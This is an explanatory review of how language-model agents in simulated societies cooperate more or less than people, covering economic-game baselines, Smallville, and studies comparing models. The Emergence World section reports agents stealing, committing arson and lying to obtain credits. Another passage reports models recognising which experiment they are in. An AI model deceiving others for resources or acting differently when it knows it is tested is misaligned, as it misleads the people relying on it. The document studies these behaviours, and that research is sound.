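# Prosocial bias in simulated societies of language-model agents, and what it does to forecasts of cooperation

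## Simulated players, the games they play and what people do in them

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play the part of people, firms or governments in a simulation. Researchers describe a situation to several copies of a model, let them interact, and treat the outcome as evidence of what the real parties would do. The method is cheap and can simulate events that can't be staged with real people, such as a nuclear crisis. But some models cooperate, give and concede more readily than the actors they represent. This error is called prosocial bias, and a simulation with this bias will predict that agreements hold where real ones would fail. Other models err in the opposite direction.

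Suppose a researcher gives five models the roles of five governments, each able to build a dangerous technology, and offers them a pact not to build it. All five sign, and over ten simulated years none of them breaks it. An analyst wants to know whether the real governments would do the same. Perhaps the incentives favour restraint, and real governments would hold back too. Or the model may cooperate whatever the incentives are, and would keep even a pact that any real government would abandon. The simulation looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the analyst needs to give the model choices for which the behaviour of real actors has already been measured. Experimental economics has many of these, in the form of small games with fixed rules that thousands of people have played for money.

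### From a prompt to a forecast

A language-model agent is a language model that receives a situation and a role, chooses an action, and receives the result before choosing again. A simulated population is a group of these agents that interact and stand in for a group of people, firms or states.

A short program runs the simulation. It writes a text prompt containing the rules, the history so far and often a persona (a description of who the agent should be, such as the head of a particular government). *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) includes an example prompt from round seven of a ten-round game. The prompt gives the two options (J and F), the points for each combination of choices, the number of rounds and the history, in which both players chose J four times before the other player switched to F for two rounds. It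 ends by asking for this round's choice. Affonso used neutral, randomised letters so that a word like "cooperate" could not influence the choice.

The program picks the choice out of the model's reply, does the same for the other player, works out the points, adds the round to the history and sends the next prompt. The model stores nothing between prompts, so the agent's only memory is the history the program pastes in, and the researcher decides how much to include.

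A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different choices. A setting called temperature controls the degree of randomness. Because a single run is weak evidence, researchers repeat it. For *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, a benchmark built around the games described below, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran each repeated game 30 times with nearly every model. If the analyst also does 30 runs and the pact survives in 27 of them, the forecast is a 90% chance that it survives.

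That figure is uncertain for two reasons. First, 30 runs give only a rough estimate of how often this model, under this prompt, keeps the pact. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74 to 97%, and 3,000 runs would narrow that range to about one percentage point either side of the estimate. Second, the real governments may not behave like the model at all, and no number of runs can show whether they do.

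*Decision Engine For Modelling AI in Society*, by Jonas, Echo and colleagues, proposes forecasting AI policy with perhaps 100,000 agents that represent policymakers, companies and workers. A user could introduce a universal basic income or a new corporate tax and see who adapts and who resists. The proposal rests partly on an earlier result, in which agents built from interviews with 1,052 people reproduced those people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Answering a survey is not the same as choosing under temptation, however, and Bin Tareaf points out that even the strongest agents of this type lose accuracy in interactive economic games, where a forecast about treaties would need it.

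### The rules of the games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. In the version Bin Tareaf uses, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who care only about their own points therefore both defect and end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. In this and every other game, defection means choosing one's own gain over the joint gain when the two conflict. For governments under a pact, cooperating means keeping the pact, and the 5 points represent the advantage of being the only one to cheat.

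If the same two players meet for ten rounds, each has a reason to cooperate early on, because the other may retaliate later against a defection. But when both know that round ten is the last, the other player can't retaliate after it, so each does better by defecting in that round. Cooperating in round nine then can't change what happens in round ten, so both defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction.

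The public goods game creates the same conflict within a group. Four players each receive 20 points and decide how many to put into a common pool. Every point in the pool returns 0.4 points to each of the four, whoever contributed it. Contributing a point therefore loses the contributor 0.6 points but returns 1.6 points to the group. Each player finishes the round with 32 points if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that player finishes with 44 points and the others with 24. Cutting emissions has roughly this structure.

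In three further games, players divide money. In the dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum with another, who must accept the decision. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split and a responder can refuse it, in which case neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, and a proposer who knows this offers as little as possible.

The trust game has two stages. In the original version, which Johnson and Mislin describe in *Cultures of Kindness*, two anonymous players start with $10 each. The sender can send any part of their $10 to the receiver, and the experimenter triples the amount sent. The receiver then decides how much, if any, to return. Since no contract binds the receiver, a sender who expects the receiver to be purely self-interested sends nothing, and the pair forgo a joint gain of up to $20.

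### What people do

Economists have published meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, for all of these games. The ultimatum figures below come from Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, who combined 75 results from 37 papers. Affonso and Bin Tareaf collected the other figures from the literature to compare with language models' results. A human baseline is the value measured for people playing the same game under the same rules.

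| Game | Quantity | Human average | Purely selfish play | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, played once | Share who cooperate | about 37% | 0% | Affonso |
| Public goods, ten rounds | Share of endowment contributed | about 50% in round 1, 15% in round 10 | 0% | Bin Tareaf |
| Dictator | Share given away | 28% | 0% | Bin Tareaf |
| Ultimatum | Share offered | 40% | the smallest possible | Oosterbeek and colleagues |
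| Ultimatum | Offers rejected | 16% | 0% | Oosterbeek and colleagues |
| Trust | Share of endowment sent | 50% | 0% | Affonso |
| Trust | Share of the tripled sum returned | 37% | 0% | Affonso |

People are less selfish than the theory assumes, but they are far from selfless. In the trust game, a sender who passes $5 of a $10 stake turns it into $15, gets 37% of that back and ends with $10.55, only 55 cents more than if they had risked nothing. Dictators give 28%, and because their recipients cannot refuse, that share is a rough measure of generosity. Proposers in the ultimatum game offer 12 percentage points more, probably in part because the other player can refuse.

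Average cooperation rates need care because human behaviour varies a great deal with the details of the experiment. The standard collection for the prisoner's dilemma, Mengel's *Risk and Temptation* (2018), covers 96 studies and more than 3,500 people. Bin Tareaf takes from it a range of 20 to 50% for average cooperation, but single experiments can fall well outside it. Heuer and Orland, in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019), recorded 75% among 48 students in Potsdam. Players in their game earned 85 cents for defecting against a cooperator, instead of 75 for cooperating, so they had little temptation to defect. But an earlier experiment with the same payoffs had found 55%, so the payoffs are only part of the explanation.

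How payoffs matter is in dispute. Write T for the temptation payoff (5 in the game above), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for the lone cooperator (0). Mengel uses three indices:

- temptation, (T − R)/T
- risk, (P − S)/P
- efficiency, (R − P)/R

In games played once, Mengel found that risk best explained the differences in cooperation. People cooperate less when a lone cooperator stands to lose more. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) re-analysed her data in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*. They kept only the 36 of 73 games in which defection always earns a player more, whatever the other does, and mutual cooperation yields the largest total. In those games, the effect of risk was no longer significant. They also ran their own experiments with 1,993 participants, varying one index at a time. The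 most consistent result was that people cooperate more when mutual cooperation brings a larger gain over mutual defection. These experiments seem to provide stronger evidence, since the games in Mengel's collection differed in many ways besides their payoffs.

These experiments also give anyone checking a simulation a better benchmark than a general average, because they include games with similar payoffs. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 give a temptation of 0.40, a risk of 1.00 and an efficiency of 0.67. The closest game in Gächter and colleagues' set has values of 0.38, 0.90 and 0.60. In that game, 38% of students at Nottingham cooperated, as did 40% of online workers who also played seven other games and 53% of online workers who played only that game. A model that cooperated 50% of the time would therefore look 13 points too generous compared with the 37% average, but about right compared with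 the online workers who played only that game.

The other games show similar variation. In the 84 trust experiments in Johnson and Mislin's working paper, the average amount sent ranged from 31 to 76% of the endowment. Their later paper, *Trust games* (2011), covers 162 experiments with more than 23,000 participants, and one of the things that affected the amount sent was whether the counterpart was simulated. The dictator average of 28% comes from a 2011 meta-study by Christoph Engel, in which 64% of dictators gave something. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, cites a 2014 re-analysis that found Engel's results robust, except that the option to take money from the other player does matter.

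Bin Tareaf notes that most of the human participants were university participants in Europe, North America and Israel, and that ultimatum offers and rejections vary considerably across cultures. A student with twenty points at stake is a poor proxy for a cabinet facing an election, and no meta-analysis covers cabinets. The human baseline is still useful because if a language model misjudges students, about whom there is a great deal of published data, there is little reason to trust it about cabinets.

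### Conditional cooperation and punishment

Contributions in public goods games start near half the endowment and then fall. The usual explanation is conditional cooperation, in which many people cooperate more when others have cooperated and less when they have not. Gächter and colleagues found signs of it even in games played once, where players must guess what the other will do. Players who expected the other to cooperate were much more likely to cooperate themselves, with a correlation of 0.48 among the students and 0.41 among the online workers.

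Contributions can collapse even when most players are willing to match others. Suppose three of four players each contribute whatever the group averaged in the previous round, starting at 10 points, and the fourth never contributes. The average in round one is 7.5, so the three give 7.5 in round two, which lowers the average to 5.6. Each round they give three quarters of what they gave before, and by round ten they are giving less than one point. If the fourth player were also a matcher, all four would give 10 points every round. Real groups are messier, but when Bin Tareaf ran a standard model of conditional cooperators, a few lines of conventional code with no language model in it, contributions fell from 48% of the endowment to 7%, much as they do among people.

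Groups of people can stop the decline in contributions if they have a way to punish. In the version of the game with costly punishment, players see what the others contributed and can then give up 1 point to remove 3 from another player. A selfish player would never do this, since the punisher loses points and gets none back directly. In human experiments, however, people do punish, and contributions rise as a result. Bin Tareaf's figure for this effect comes from a single experiment conducted in 2000, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. The effect matters to forecasters because treaties often rely on sanctions, and a simulation that correctly predicts how parties behave without sanctions may still be wrong about how they respond to them.

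### Measuring the bias

Prosocial bias is the amount by which simulated agents cooperate, give or concede more than the actors they represent, in the same situation. As a formula it is a subtraction:

bias = simulated rate − human rate

If agents cooperate 70% of the time where people cooperate 40% of the time, the bias is +30 percentage points. If the agents cooperate only 10% of the time, it is −30. The sign matters as much as the size, because a simulation with a negative bias will predict broken agreements that real parties would have kept. It is just as important to compare agents and people in the same situation. Subtracting people's 37% cooperation rate in games played once from a model's average over ten rounds mixes two different games. People who play a known number of rounds cooperate less and less as the end approaches, and Affonso puts their usual rate in the final round at 10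 to 20%.

Even if a simulation's average bias is zero, its agents may differ from people in dispersion, which is how much individuals in a population vary in their behaviour. Two populations could both cooperate 40% of the time even if every member of one cooperates with a probability of 40%, while in the other four members in ten always cooperate and six never do. A pact that a single persistent cheat can wreck will fare differently in the two. Actual people fall somewhere between these extremes. Over the eight games that Gächter and colleagues set their students, 25% defected every time, 8% cooperated every time, and 67% did some of each. There is no obvious reason to expect five copies of one model with nearly identical prompts to reproduce that mixture.

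Even a population with the right average and dispersion can have the wrong rule for responding to what others do. Affonso measures this rule with two probabilities. Reciprocation is the chance that a player cooperates after the other player has cooperated, and forgiveness is the chance that it cooperates after the other has defected. A strict conditional cooperator always reciprocates and never forgives, while an unconditional cooperator always does both. In a group where everybody cooperates, the two types have identical records until somebody defects.

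None of the five governments ever broke the pact, so the ten years of records don't show how the others would have responded to a breach. The analyst could ask the researcher to script one government to cheat in year three and rerun the simulation. If the other four carry on as before, the original result provides very little evidence about deterrence, however many runs produced it.

### When the agents are the subject

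Everything so far assumes that the simulated actors stand for people, or for institutions that people run, but sometimes the question is about AI agents themselves. Companies have begun to let such agents buy, negotiate and settle disputes for them, and Affonso's study put 25 models from seven developers through 38 games to learn how the agents behave. Human behaviour is the wrong baseline in that setting. If a model cooperates in 70% of rounds, that rate is the finding rather than a bias to correct, and adjusting it towards the human rate would make the forecast worse.

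The forecast can still go wrong if the agent in the experiment isn't the one that companies deploy. Affonso found that cooperation shifted sharply between successive generations of the same developer's models, so the difference can be large. The instructions may differ too, and an agent told to get the best price may not play the way it does with no instructions.

Some forecasts involve both human and AI decisions. Ministers may decide whether to keep a pact, for example, but leave inspections and day-to-day bargaining to AI agents. The analyst should compare the simulated governments with human behaviour when forecasting the ministers' decision. The model's behaviour in the simulation is direct evidence of how the inspections and bargaining will go, as long as the ministries use the same model with similar instructions.

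## Simulated towns, polite and violent

Several research groups have simulated whole towns of language-model agents, who can gossip, make plans, hold grudges and forget appointments. The agents in the first widely known town seemed too friendly. Three years later, a company ran five towns under the same rules, and in three of them the agents committed hundreds of crimes.

### Smallville

In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, Morris and colleagues put 25 agents in Smallville, a village in the style of the video game The Sims, with a café, a bar, a college and a few shops. All 25 ran for two days of game time on gpt-3.5-turbo, then a model behind ChatGPT. Each agent started from a one-paragraph description of a person. John Lin, for instance, runs the pharmacy, loves to help people and lives with his wife Mei, a professor, and their son Eddy.

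In a ten-round game, a program can paste the whole history into every prompt. Two days in a village produce far more history than gpt-3.5-turbo could take in, so the program had to select what each agent remembered. It wrote everything an agent did or saw into a dated list, the memory stream. Before a decision it scored every entry on three measures:

- recency, which shrinks by 0.5% for each game hour since the program last retrieved the entry
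- importance, a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gave each new entry (cleaning a room got 2, asking a crush out got 8)
- relevance, meaning how close the entry is in meaning to the situation at hand

The program rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1, added the three together and put the top entries into the prompt.

Two or three times a day, the program also showed the model an agent's 100 latest memories, prompted it to list questions they could answer, and stored the resulting conclusions as new memories. Park and colleagues called this reflection. When asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, an agent called Klaus picked Maria, who shared his interest in research. Without reflection, he picked a dormitory neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. The model also planned each agent's day, first in five to eight blocks, then in hours, and finally in stretches of 5 to 15 minutes.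 An agent without a plan would eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one.

The best-known result comes from a simulation in which Park and colleagues gave one agent, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party at the café. She invited the agents she met, and the news spread until 13 of the 25 agents, including Isabella, knew about it. Five of the twelve guests came. Of the seven who didn't, three said they had other commitments, and four said they were interested but never planned to go.

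One problem Park and colleagues report is that instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions, seemed to make the agents "more polite and cooperative overall". Mei greeted her own husband formally at the start of conversations. The agents also seemed "overly cooperative with one another". When others proposed that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event to her party, she rarely said no, although neither suited her character. Later she told an interviewer that she was very interested in literature.

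This is early but weak evidence of prosocial bias. Park and colleagues didn't count refusals or run the village on a model without instruction tuning, so their claim that instruction tuning caused the bias is a guess (a later section covers the evidence for it). Isabella's new taste for literature suggests how a small bias could grow in a long simulation. Each time she agreed to something, the agreement went into her memory stream and could reappear in the prompts for later decisions.

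### Five worlds under one set of rules

In spring 2026 the company Emergence AI ran a much harsher experiment. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five worlds of ten agents each, which ran for 15 days. Four worlds each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The agents had more than 120 tools for actions such as sending messages, writing blog posts, voting, punching each other, stealing and setting buildings on fire.

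Each agent's energy ran down constantly, and the agent died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits. Agents could ask for credits, steal them, or earn them by presenting their achievements to the other agents, who voted on who deserved a grant. Town hall proposals passed with the support of 70% of the agents, and could change the constitution or permanently remove an agent. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding.

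The crime counts in the table come from Emergence AI's web report, *Emergence World*. The last column gives the lies that Akkil and colleagues could confirm against the simulation's records.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about four days) | 183 | 4 |
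| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 |

The totals are rough. For the mixed world, Akkil and colleagues' own breakdown by agent adds up to 237 crimes, not 352. The figures come from one run per world, though the company ran each world several times and found the same broad pattern. The company used cheaper models rather than the developers' best.

Fortune (2026) described the Claude world as a largely stable democratic society with zero crime. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour, despite an instruction in the prompt not to vote for everything. Emergence AI calls this a rubber stamp, and it looks similar to Isabella's trouble with saying no. The 98% may overstate the agreement, though, because a proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its proposer had backed it. The average proposal drew 5.7 votes, so agents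 who would have objected may often have arrived too late.

The Claude agents were also not especially honest. In nearly all the 18 confirmed lies, an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none while it still held some. (A lie told to five agents counts as five.) The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes either, but they cast no votes and died because they didn't do what they needed to do to survive. A low crime count can therefore come from cooperation or from doing very little.

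The most useful episode for forecasting a pact involves Kade, a "risk researcher" agent running on Claude. Kade committed no crimes in the all-Claude world. In the mixed world, a Gemini agent called Flora burned down Kade's home and the library twice each. On day ten Kade threatened Flora and then stole from her twice. Nobody committed arson in the all-Claude world, and nothing there had shown that Kade would retaliate. But Kade is one agent in one run, and the other Claude agent in the mixed world committed no crimes.

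Grok agents changed in the opposite direction. About 4.6% of their actions broke the rules in the Grok-only world, but only 0.4% did in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that calmer neighbours restrained them. The three Grok agents in the mixed world may also have had fewer others around who would retaliate. Either way, a population built from copies of one model can exaggerate that model's habits, which is a concern for any simulation that uses the same model for every government.

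Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the researchers think the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. The logs don't fit this explanation well. In the Grok world, agents threw the first punches within hours, and five had committed violations by the end of the first day. In the Gemini world, crimes rose at a nearly constant rate throughout. The explanation fits the headline's "self-destruction" better. An agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal after its relationships and the town's governance had broken down.

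The prompts probably account for some of the violence. Each agent had to maintain a level of "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to raise it, though it also described physical violence as criminal. The "conflict mediator" had instructions to manufacture conflict, including through physical confrontations, and the intelligence specialist's instructions included "Take what you can". All five worlds had the same prompts, so the prompts can't explain why the worlds differed, but they make it hard to tell how much crime any of the models would commit without such encouragement.

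### Why neither experiment can measure the bias

These towns have no human baseline, because no group of people has lived in Smallville with those 25 biographies or spent 15 days in a town where they had to win grants to stay alive. Five of the twelve guests invited to Isabella's party came, but without a baseline we can't tell whether that is too many, too few or about right compared with what people would do.

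The comparison between models is still informative. Under the same rules and with the same roles, rule-breaking made up 0% of actions in the Claude world and 5.3% in the Gemini world, so at least one of these models does not match how people would behave in that town. A researcher who had run only one world would not have seen this difference, and might have reported that societies of agents are peaceful or violent, depending on the model.

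The 2026 worlds are also harder to read as evidence about people because Akkil and colleagues were studying AI agents themselves, not using them as human stand-ins. Smallville's agents had human lives and jobs, whereas the opening of the later experiment's prompt described each agent as an advanced AI agent in an agent civilisation. The prompt also named the model the agent ran on.

### An audit of 42 simulation papers

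Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, collected 42 papers that use groups of language-model agents to simulate human behaviour. They could evaluate 34 of them, and checked each for six flaws. The name comes from the initials of the principles that the flaws violate:

- Profile: the agents are copies of one model with nothing but a name to tell them apart.
- Interaction: an agent never meets the others, and only reads a line such as "ten others chose A".
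- Memory: the agents pass information on without keeping any of it.
- Minimal control: the prompt tells the agents to show the very behaviour under study.
- Unawareness: the set-up is so familiar that the model can tell which experiment it is in.
- Realism: the researchers compare their results with a mathematical theory instead of data on people.

Only three papers passed on all six.

To test for unawareness, Zhou and colleagues showed five models the instructions from each paper and asked them what the study was about. The models were right 47.6% of the time. People who know what an experiment is for often give the answer that seems expected or respectable, and models may do the same. A model that recognises the prisoner's dilemma might cooperate because cooperating looks good, or defect because textbooks call defection the rational choice.

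A model that can name an experiment when asked doesn't necessarily think about it while playing. One of the five experiments that Zhou and colleagues re-ran gives better evidence that models do. It concerned a theory in social psychology that relationships among three people settle into balanced patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. When the prompt listed who liked whom, agents often cited the theory in their reasoning, and 60.7% of the groups ended up balanced. When agents had to infer the relationships from conversation, the share fell to 34.4%. Changes to the agents' profiles caused part of the drop, but hiding the purpose of the experiment caused more of it.

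Another re-run shows how a prompt can produce the result a study reports. In a study of how fake news spreads, the original instructions told agents to display confirmation bias, the habit of believing whatever fits one's existing views. Removing that sentence lowered the share of agents who believed the news from 56% to 33%. But fixing flaws doesn't always make a result disappear. In a simulation of how social networks grow, the corrected version was closer to real Twitter data than the original.

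The Smallville paper is one of the three that passed the audit on every count, and the one whose creators thought their agents were too cooperative. The audit can detect a badly designed experiment, but a simulation built on a biased model can still pass. The 2026 worlds came too late for the audit but would probably have failed on minimal control, because Zhou and colleagues object to profiles written to bring about a particular outcome, and a mediator told to create conflict comes close to that.

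### The dispute over validation

Researchers disagree about how far to use these simulations before checking them against people. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, think they are already good enough for pilot studies and exploratory work. Their strongest evidence is a test in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. After a correction for measurement error, it predicted 91% of the variation in how much each treatment changed people's average responses. They also cite the agents built from interviews with people.

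They list five challenges, all of which they regard as tractable. One is sycophancy, a model's tendency to produce whatever will please the user. They warn that a "friendly" model may give unrealistically agreeable or prosocial responses, and suggest asking the model to predict what a person would do, as an expert would, instead of asking it to play that person.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, are more pessimistic. They reviewed 35 papers and found that many relied for validation on plausible-looking behaviour, or on measures only loosely connected to what the simulation was meant to explain. Social scientists have built simulated societies since the 1970s, mostly from agents that follow a few simple rules, and have always struggled to show that these resemble real ones. Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models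 may make the problem worse. Nobody can inspect a model's rules, its output varies from run to run, and its training data includes the social science literature, so an effect that seems to emerge from the agents' interaction may instead come from that literature.

Smallville shows that plausibility proves little. Park and colleagues asked 100 people to rank answers to interview questions by believability. Some answers came from the agents, and others came from human workers who had watched a replay of an agent's life and answered as that agent. The evaluators found the full version of the agents more believable than the humans.

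The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of study. Predicting the effect of a treatment doesn't require agents to interact, whereas Larooij and Törnberg excluded studies whose agents don't. A model can predict individual responses well and still get a society wrong, because small errors can compound once agents react to one another. Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for now where finding interesting possibilities matters more than avoiding false positives. For a government deciding whether to rely on a treaty, avoiding false positives matters more, so the stricter standard seems right even on the optimists' terms. Larooij and Törnberg ask researchers to test the outcome the simulation is meant to inform, use data from people, and report results from several runs.

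*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) takes a position in between. It mainly objects that models behave like an "average persona". When GPT-4 played a number-picking game, it favoured 33, 50 and 66, as people do, but chose the numbers in between far less often. Of the 21 simulation studies the paper reviews, fewer than half checked how much the agents varied, and most of those that did found less variety than among people. Where variety is lacking, the paper recommends that researchers claim only broad patterns in group behaviour. Under that rule, an analyst could report that a simulated pact tends to weaken after one member cheats, but not that it has a 90% chance of surviving.

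## The prisoner's dilemma: early chatbots and later models compared with people

The simulated towns had no human baseline, but the prisoner's dilemma has a good one, and researchers have been testing chatbots on it since 2023. The first results suggested that language models were more cooperative than people. Studies of more models have since found some that almost never cooperate.

### ChatGPT and 88,595 people

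*A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) compared ChatGPT with 108,314 people from more than 50 countries. Of these, 88,595 had played economic games on an online platform for classrooms, and the rest had taken a personality test. Most of the players were college or high school students. Mei and colleagues gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models then behind ChatGPT, 30 times for each role. The games were the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games, a risk-taking game, and a five-round prisoner's dilemma.

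In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated 92% of the time and GPT-3.5 77%, while 45% of people did so. That is a bias of +47 percentage points for GPT-4 and +32 for GPT-3.5. Both chatbots also gave more on average than people did in the dictator game, offered more in the ultimatum game, returned more in the trust game and put more into the common pool. Many people gave, returned or contributed nothing, which neither chatbot ever did.

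Mei and colleagues then looked for a single goal that would predict the chatbots' choices. The best fit was a goal that gives equal weight to a player's own points and the partner's. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player with that goal always cooperates. If the partner cooperates, cooperating gives the two an average of 3 points and defecting gives them 2.5. If the partner defects, cooperating gives them an average of 2.5 and defecting gives them 1.

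GPT-4 scored higher in agreeableness than only 32% of people on the personality test. Anyone using that score to predict GPT-4's play would probably have underestimated how much it cooperated.

Mei and colleagues tested chatbots by drawing one choice from a chatbot and one from a random person. The choice that was more common among people won. Across all the games, GPT-4's choices won or tied more often than a second random person's did, so it passed. It did badly in the prisoner's dilemma, where it lost half the time and won only 4% of the time, because a small majority of people defect and GPT-4 rarely did. Passing this test wouldn't make a model a good stand-in for a population, because a model that always defected would never lose in this prisoner's dilemma, even though 45% of people cooperate.

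GPT-4's choices also varied less than people's. Mei and colleagues point out that they asked one chatbot the same question 30 times, and that a single person might be just as consistent. Even so, a simulated population made from copies of that chatbot would vary too little.

GPT-4 looks much less kind in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023). It played ten rounds against a scripted player that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. After that defection GPT-4 never cooperated again, whereas a player who weighted both sides' points equally would have kept cooperating. When Akata and colleagues added to the prompt that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating in round three.

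The two results don't have to conflict, because a player can open with cooperation and still punish a single defection for the rest of the game, a strategy called grim trigger. The first-round figures from Mei and colleagues can't distinguish this strategy from unconditional cooperation. Cooperation between grim-trigger players would end with the first misunderstanding.

### A hundred rounds against a random opponent

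*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) studied how models respond to defection over a much longer game. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 play 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. They varied this probability from 0 to 1 and ran each version of the game 100 times.

Fontana and colleagues first checked whether the models understood the game, since any sequence of choices could look like a strategy. In each round of trial games, they asked the models about the rules ("What is the lowest payoff player A can get in a single round?"), earlier rounds, and the running totals. The models got most types of question right at least 80% of the time. Llama 2 did poorly on the totals until the researchers added them to the prompt.

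Llama 2's cooperation also depended on how much of the game's history the prompt contained. Against an opponent that always defected, it learned to defect within about ten rounds, as it should. But when the prompt contained the whole history, it later began cooperating again, and did so every time after round 50. With only the last ten rounds in the prompt, it kept defecting. Fontana and colleagues suspect that the return to cooperation came from a mixture of a preference for positive-sounding options and trouble with long prompts, and they used the ten-round memory from then on. A ten-round experiment would not have revealed the problem, and researchers running a longer one without this check could have mistaken it for extreme forgiveness.

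They scored each model's play on several traits. Three of them matter most here:

- A player is nice in a given game if it isn't the first to defect.
- It is forgiving to the extent that it returns to cooperation when an opponent who defected starts cooperating again.
- It is retaliatory to the extent that it answers an unprovoked defection by defecting in the next round.

All three models were usually nice, but they differed in how they treated opponents who occasionally defected. Llama 2 almost never cooperated with opponents who cooperated in less than 40% of rounds. Its cooperation rose steeply when opponents cooperated in 60 to 70% of rounds, and above that range it was forgiving and rarely retaliated. GPT-3.5's cooperation rose more gradually. It cooperated in 20 to 40% of rounds even with hostile opponents, and never quite cooperated fully with friendly ones.

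Llama 3, the exception, cooperated less than 30% of the time with every opponent that ever defected and nearly 100% of the time with one that never did. Grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until the opponent first defects and then always defecting, produces this pattern. Against an opponent who cooperates in 90% of rounds, the first defection comes after about ten rounds on average, so a grim-trigger player cooperates in only about ten rounds out of 100.

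Fontana and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were more cooperative than people, and that Llama 3 was closer to them. The comparison is loose because the human data came from earlier experiments, and no people played against the random opponents that the models faced. A random opponent doesn't react to what the player does, so defecting always scores more. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player facing someone who cooperates 80% of the time averages 2.4 points per round by cooperating and 4.2 by defecting. People might have worked this out over 100 rounds and defected more than they do against each other. The study is therefore stronger evidence of differences between models than of how much any model differs from people.

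### Twenty-five models, and how they change between versions

By April 2026, when Affonso published results for 25 models, the differences had become large, with cooperation ranging from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how cooperation changed between versions in several product lines.

| Product line | Cooperation rate, from older to newer |
|---|---|
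| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% |
| OpenAI, large models | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Gemini Flash | 2.0 8.3%, 2.5 28.5%, 3 56.8% |
| Google, Gemini Pro | 3 56.2%, 3.1 35.7% |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet | 4.5 69.0%, 4.6 70.9% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus | 4.5 70.4%, 4.6 71.5% |

OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative, while Google's Flash models became much more so. The larger models don't follow either trend. GPT-5.4 recovered most of the cooperation that GPT-5.3 had lost, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 20 percentage points less than its predecessor. Affonso's headline figure for OpenAI, a 33-fold fall in cooperation, compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which belongs to a smaller class of model. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, cooperation fell eightfold and the defection rate roughly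 doubled, from 50 to 94%. Affonso mistakenly warns that a company making this upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times more often.

Nobody outside these companies can say what caused the changes. Affonso attributes them to differences in training after the initial text-prediction stage, but notes that the data can't identify the mechanism. Reasoning mode made little difference here. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without it and 39.3% with it. Reasoning mode matters more in some public goods experiments.

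Affonso also suggests that more capable models from the same developer cooperate more. Part of the evidence is that Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time and its cheaper Haiku only 40%. But the two groups faced different opponents. To save money, Affonso ran the larger models only against scripted strategies, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move, and only once per combination of game and strategy. The cheaper models also played each other, and some of those opponents hardly ever cooperated.

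The effect of this can be estimated from how each model responded to its opponents. Haiku cooperated 68.5% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 5.1% after an opponent had defected. Its opponents cooperated in about 50% of rounds, while those of Opus 4.6 did so in 72%. With opponents as cooperative as Opus's, Haiku would have cooperated in about

0.72 × 68.5% + 0.28 × 5.1% ≈ 51%

of rounds. That would remove over a third of the gap. The estimate is rough, since some opponents cooperate only with players who cooperate first, and Opus may have earned part of its better treatment.

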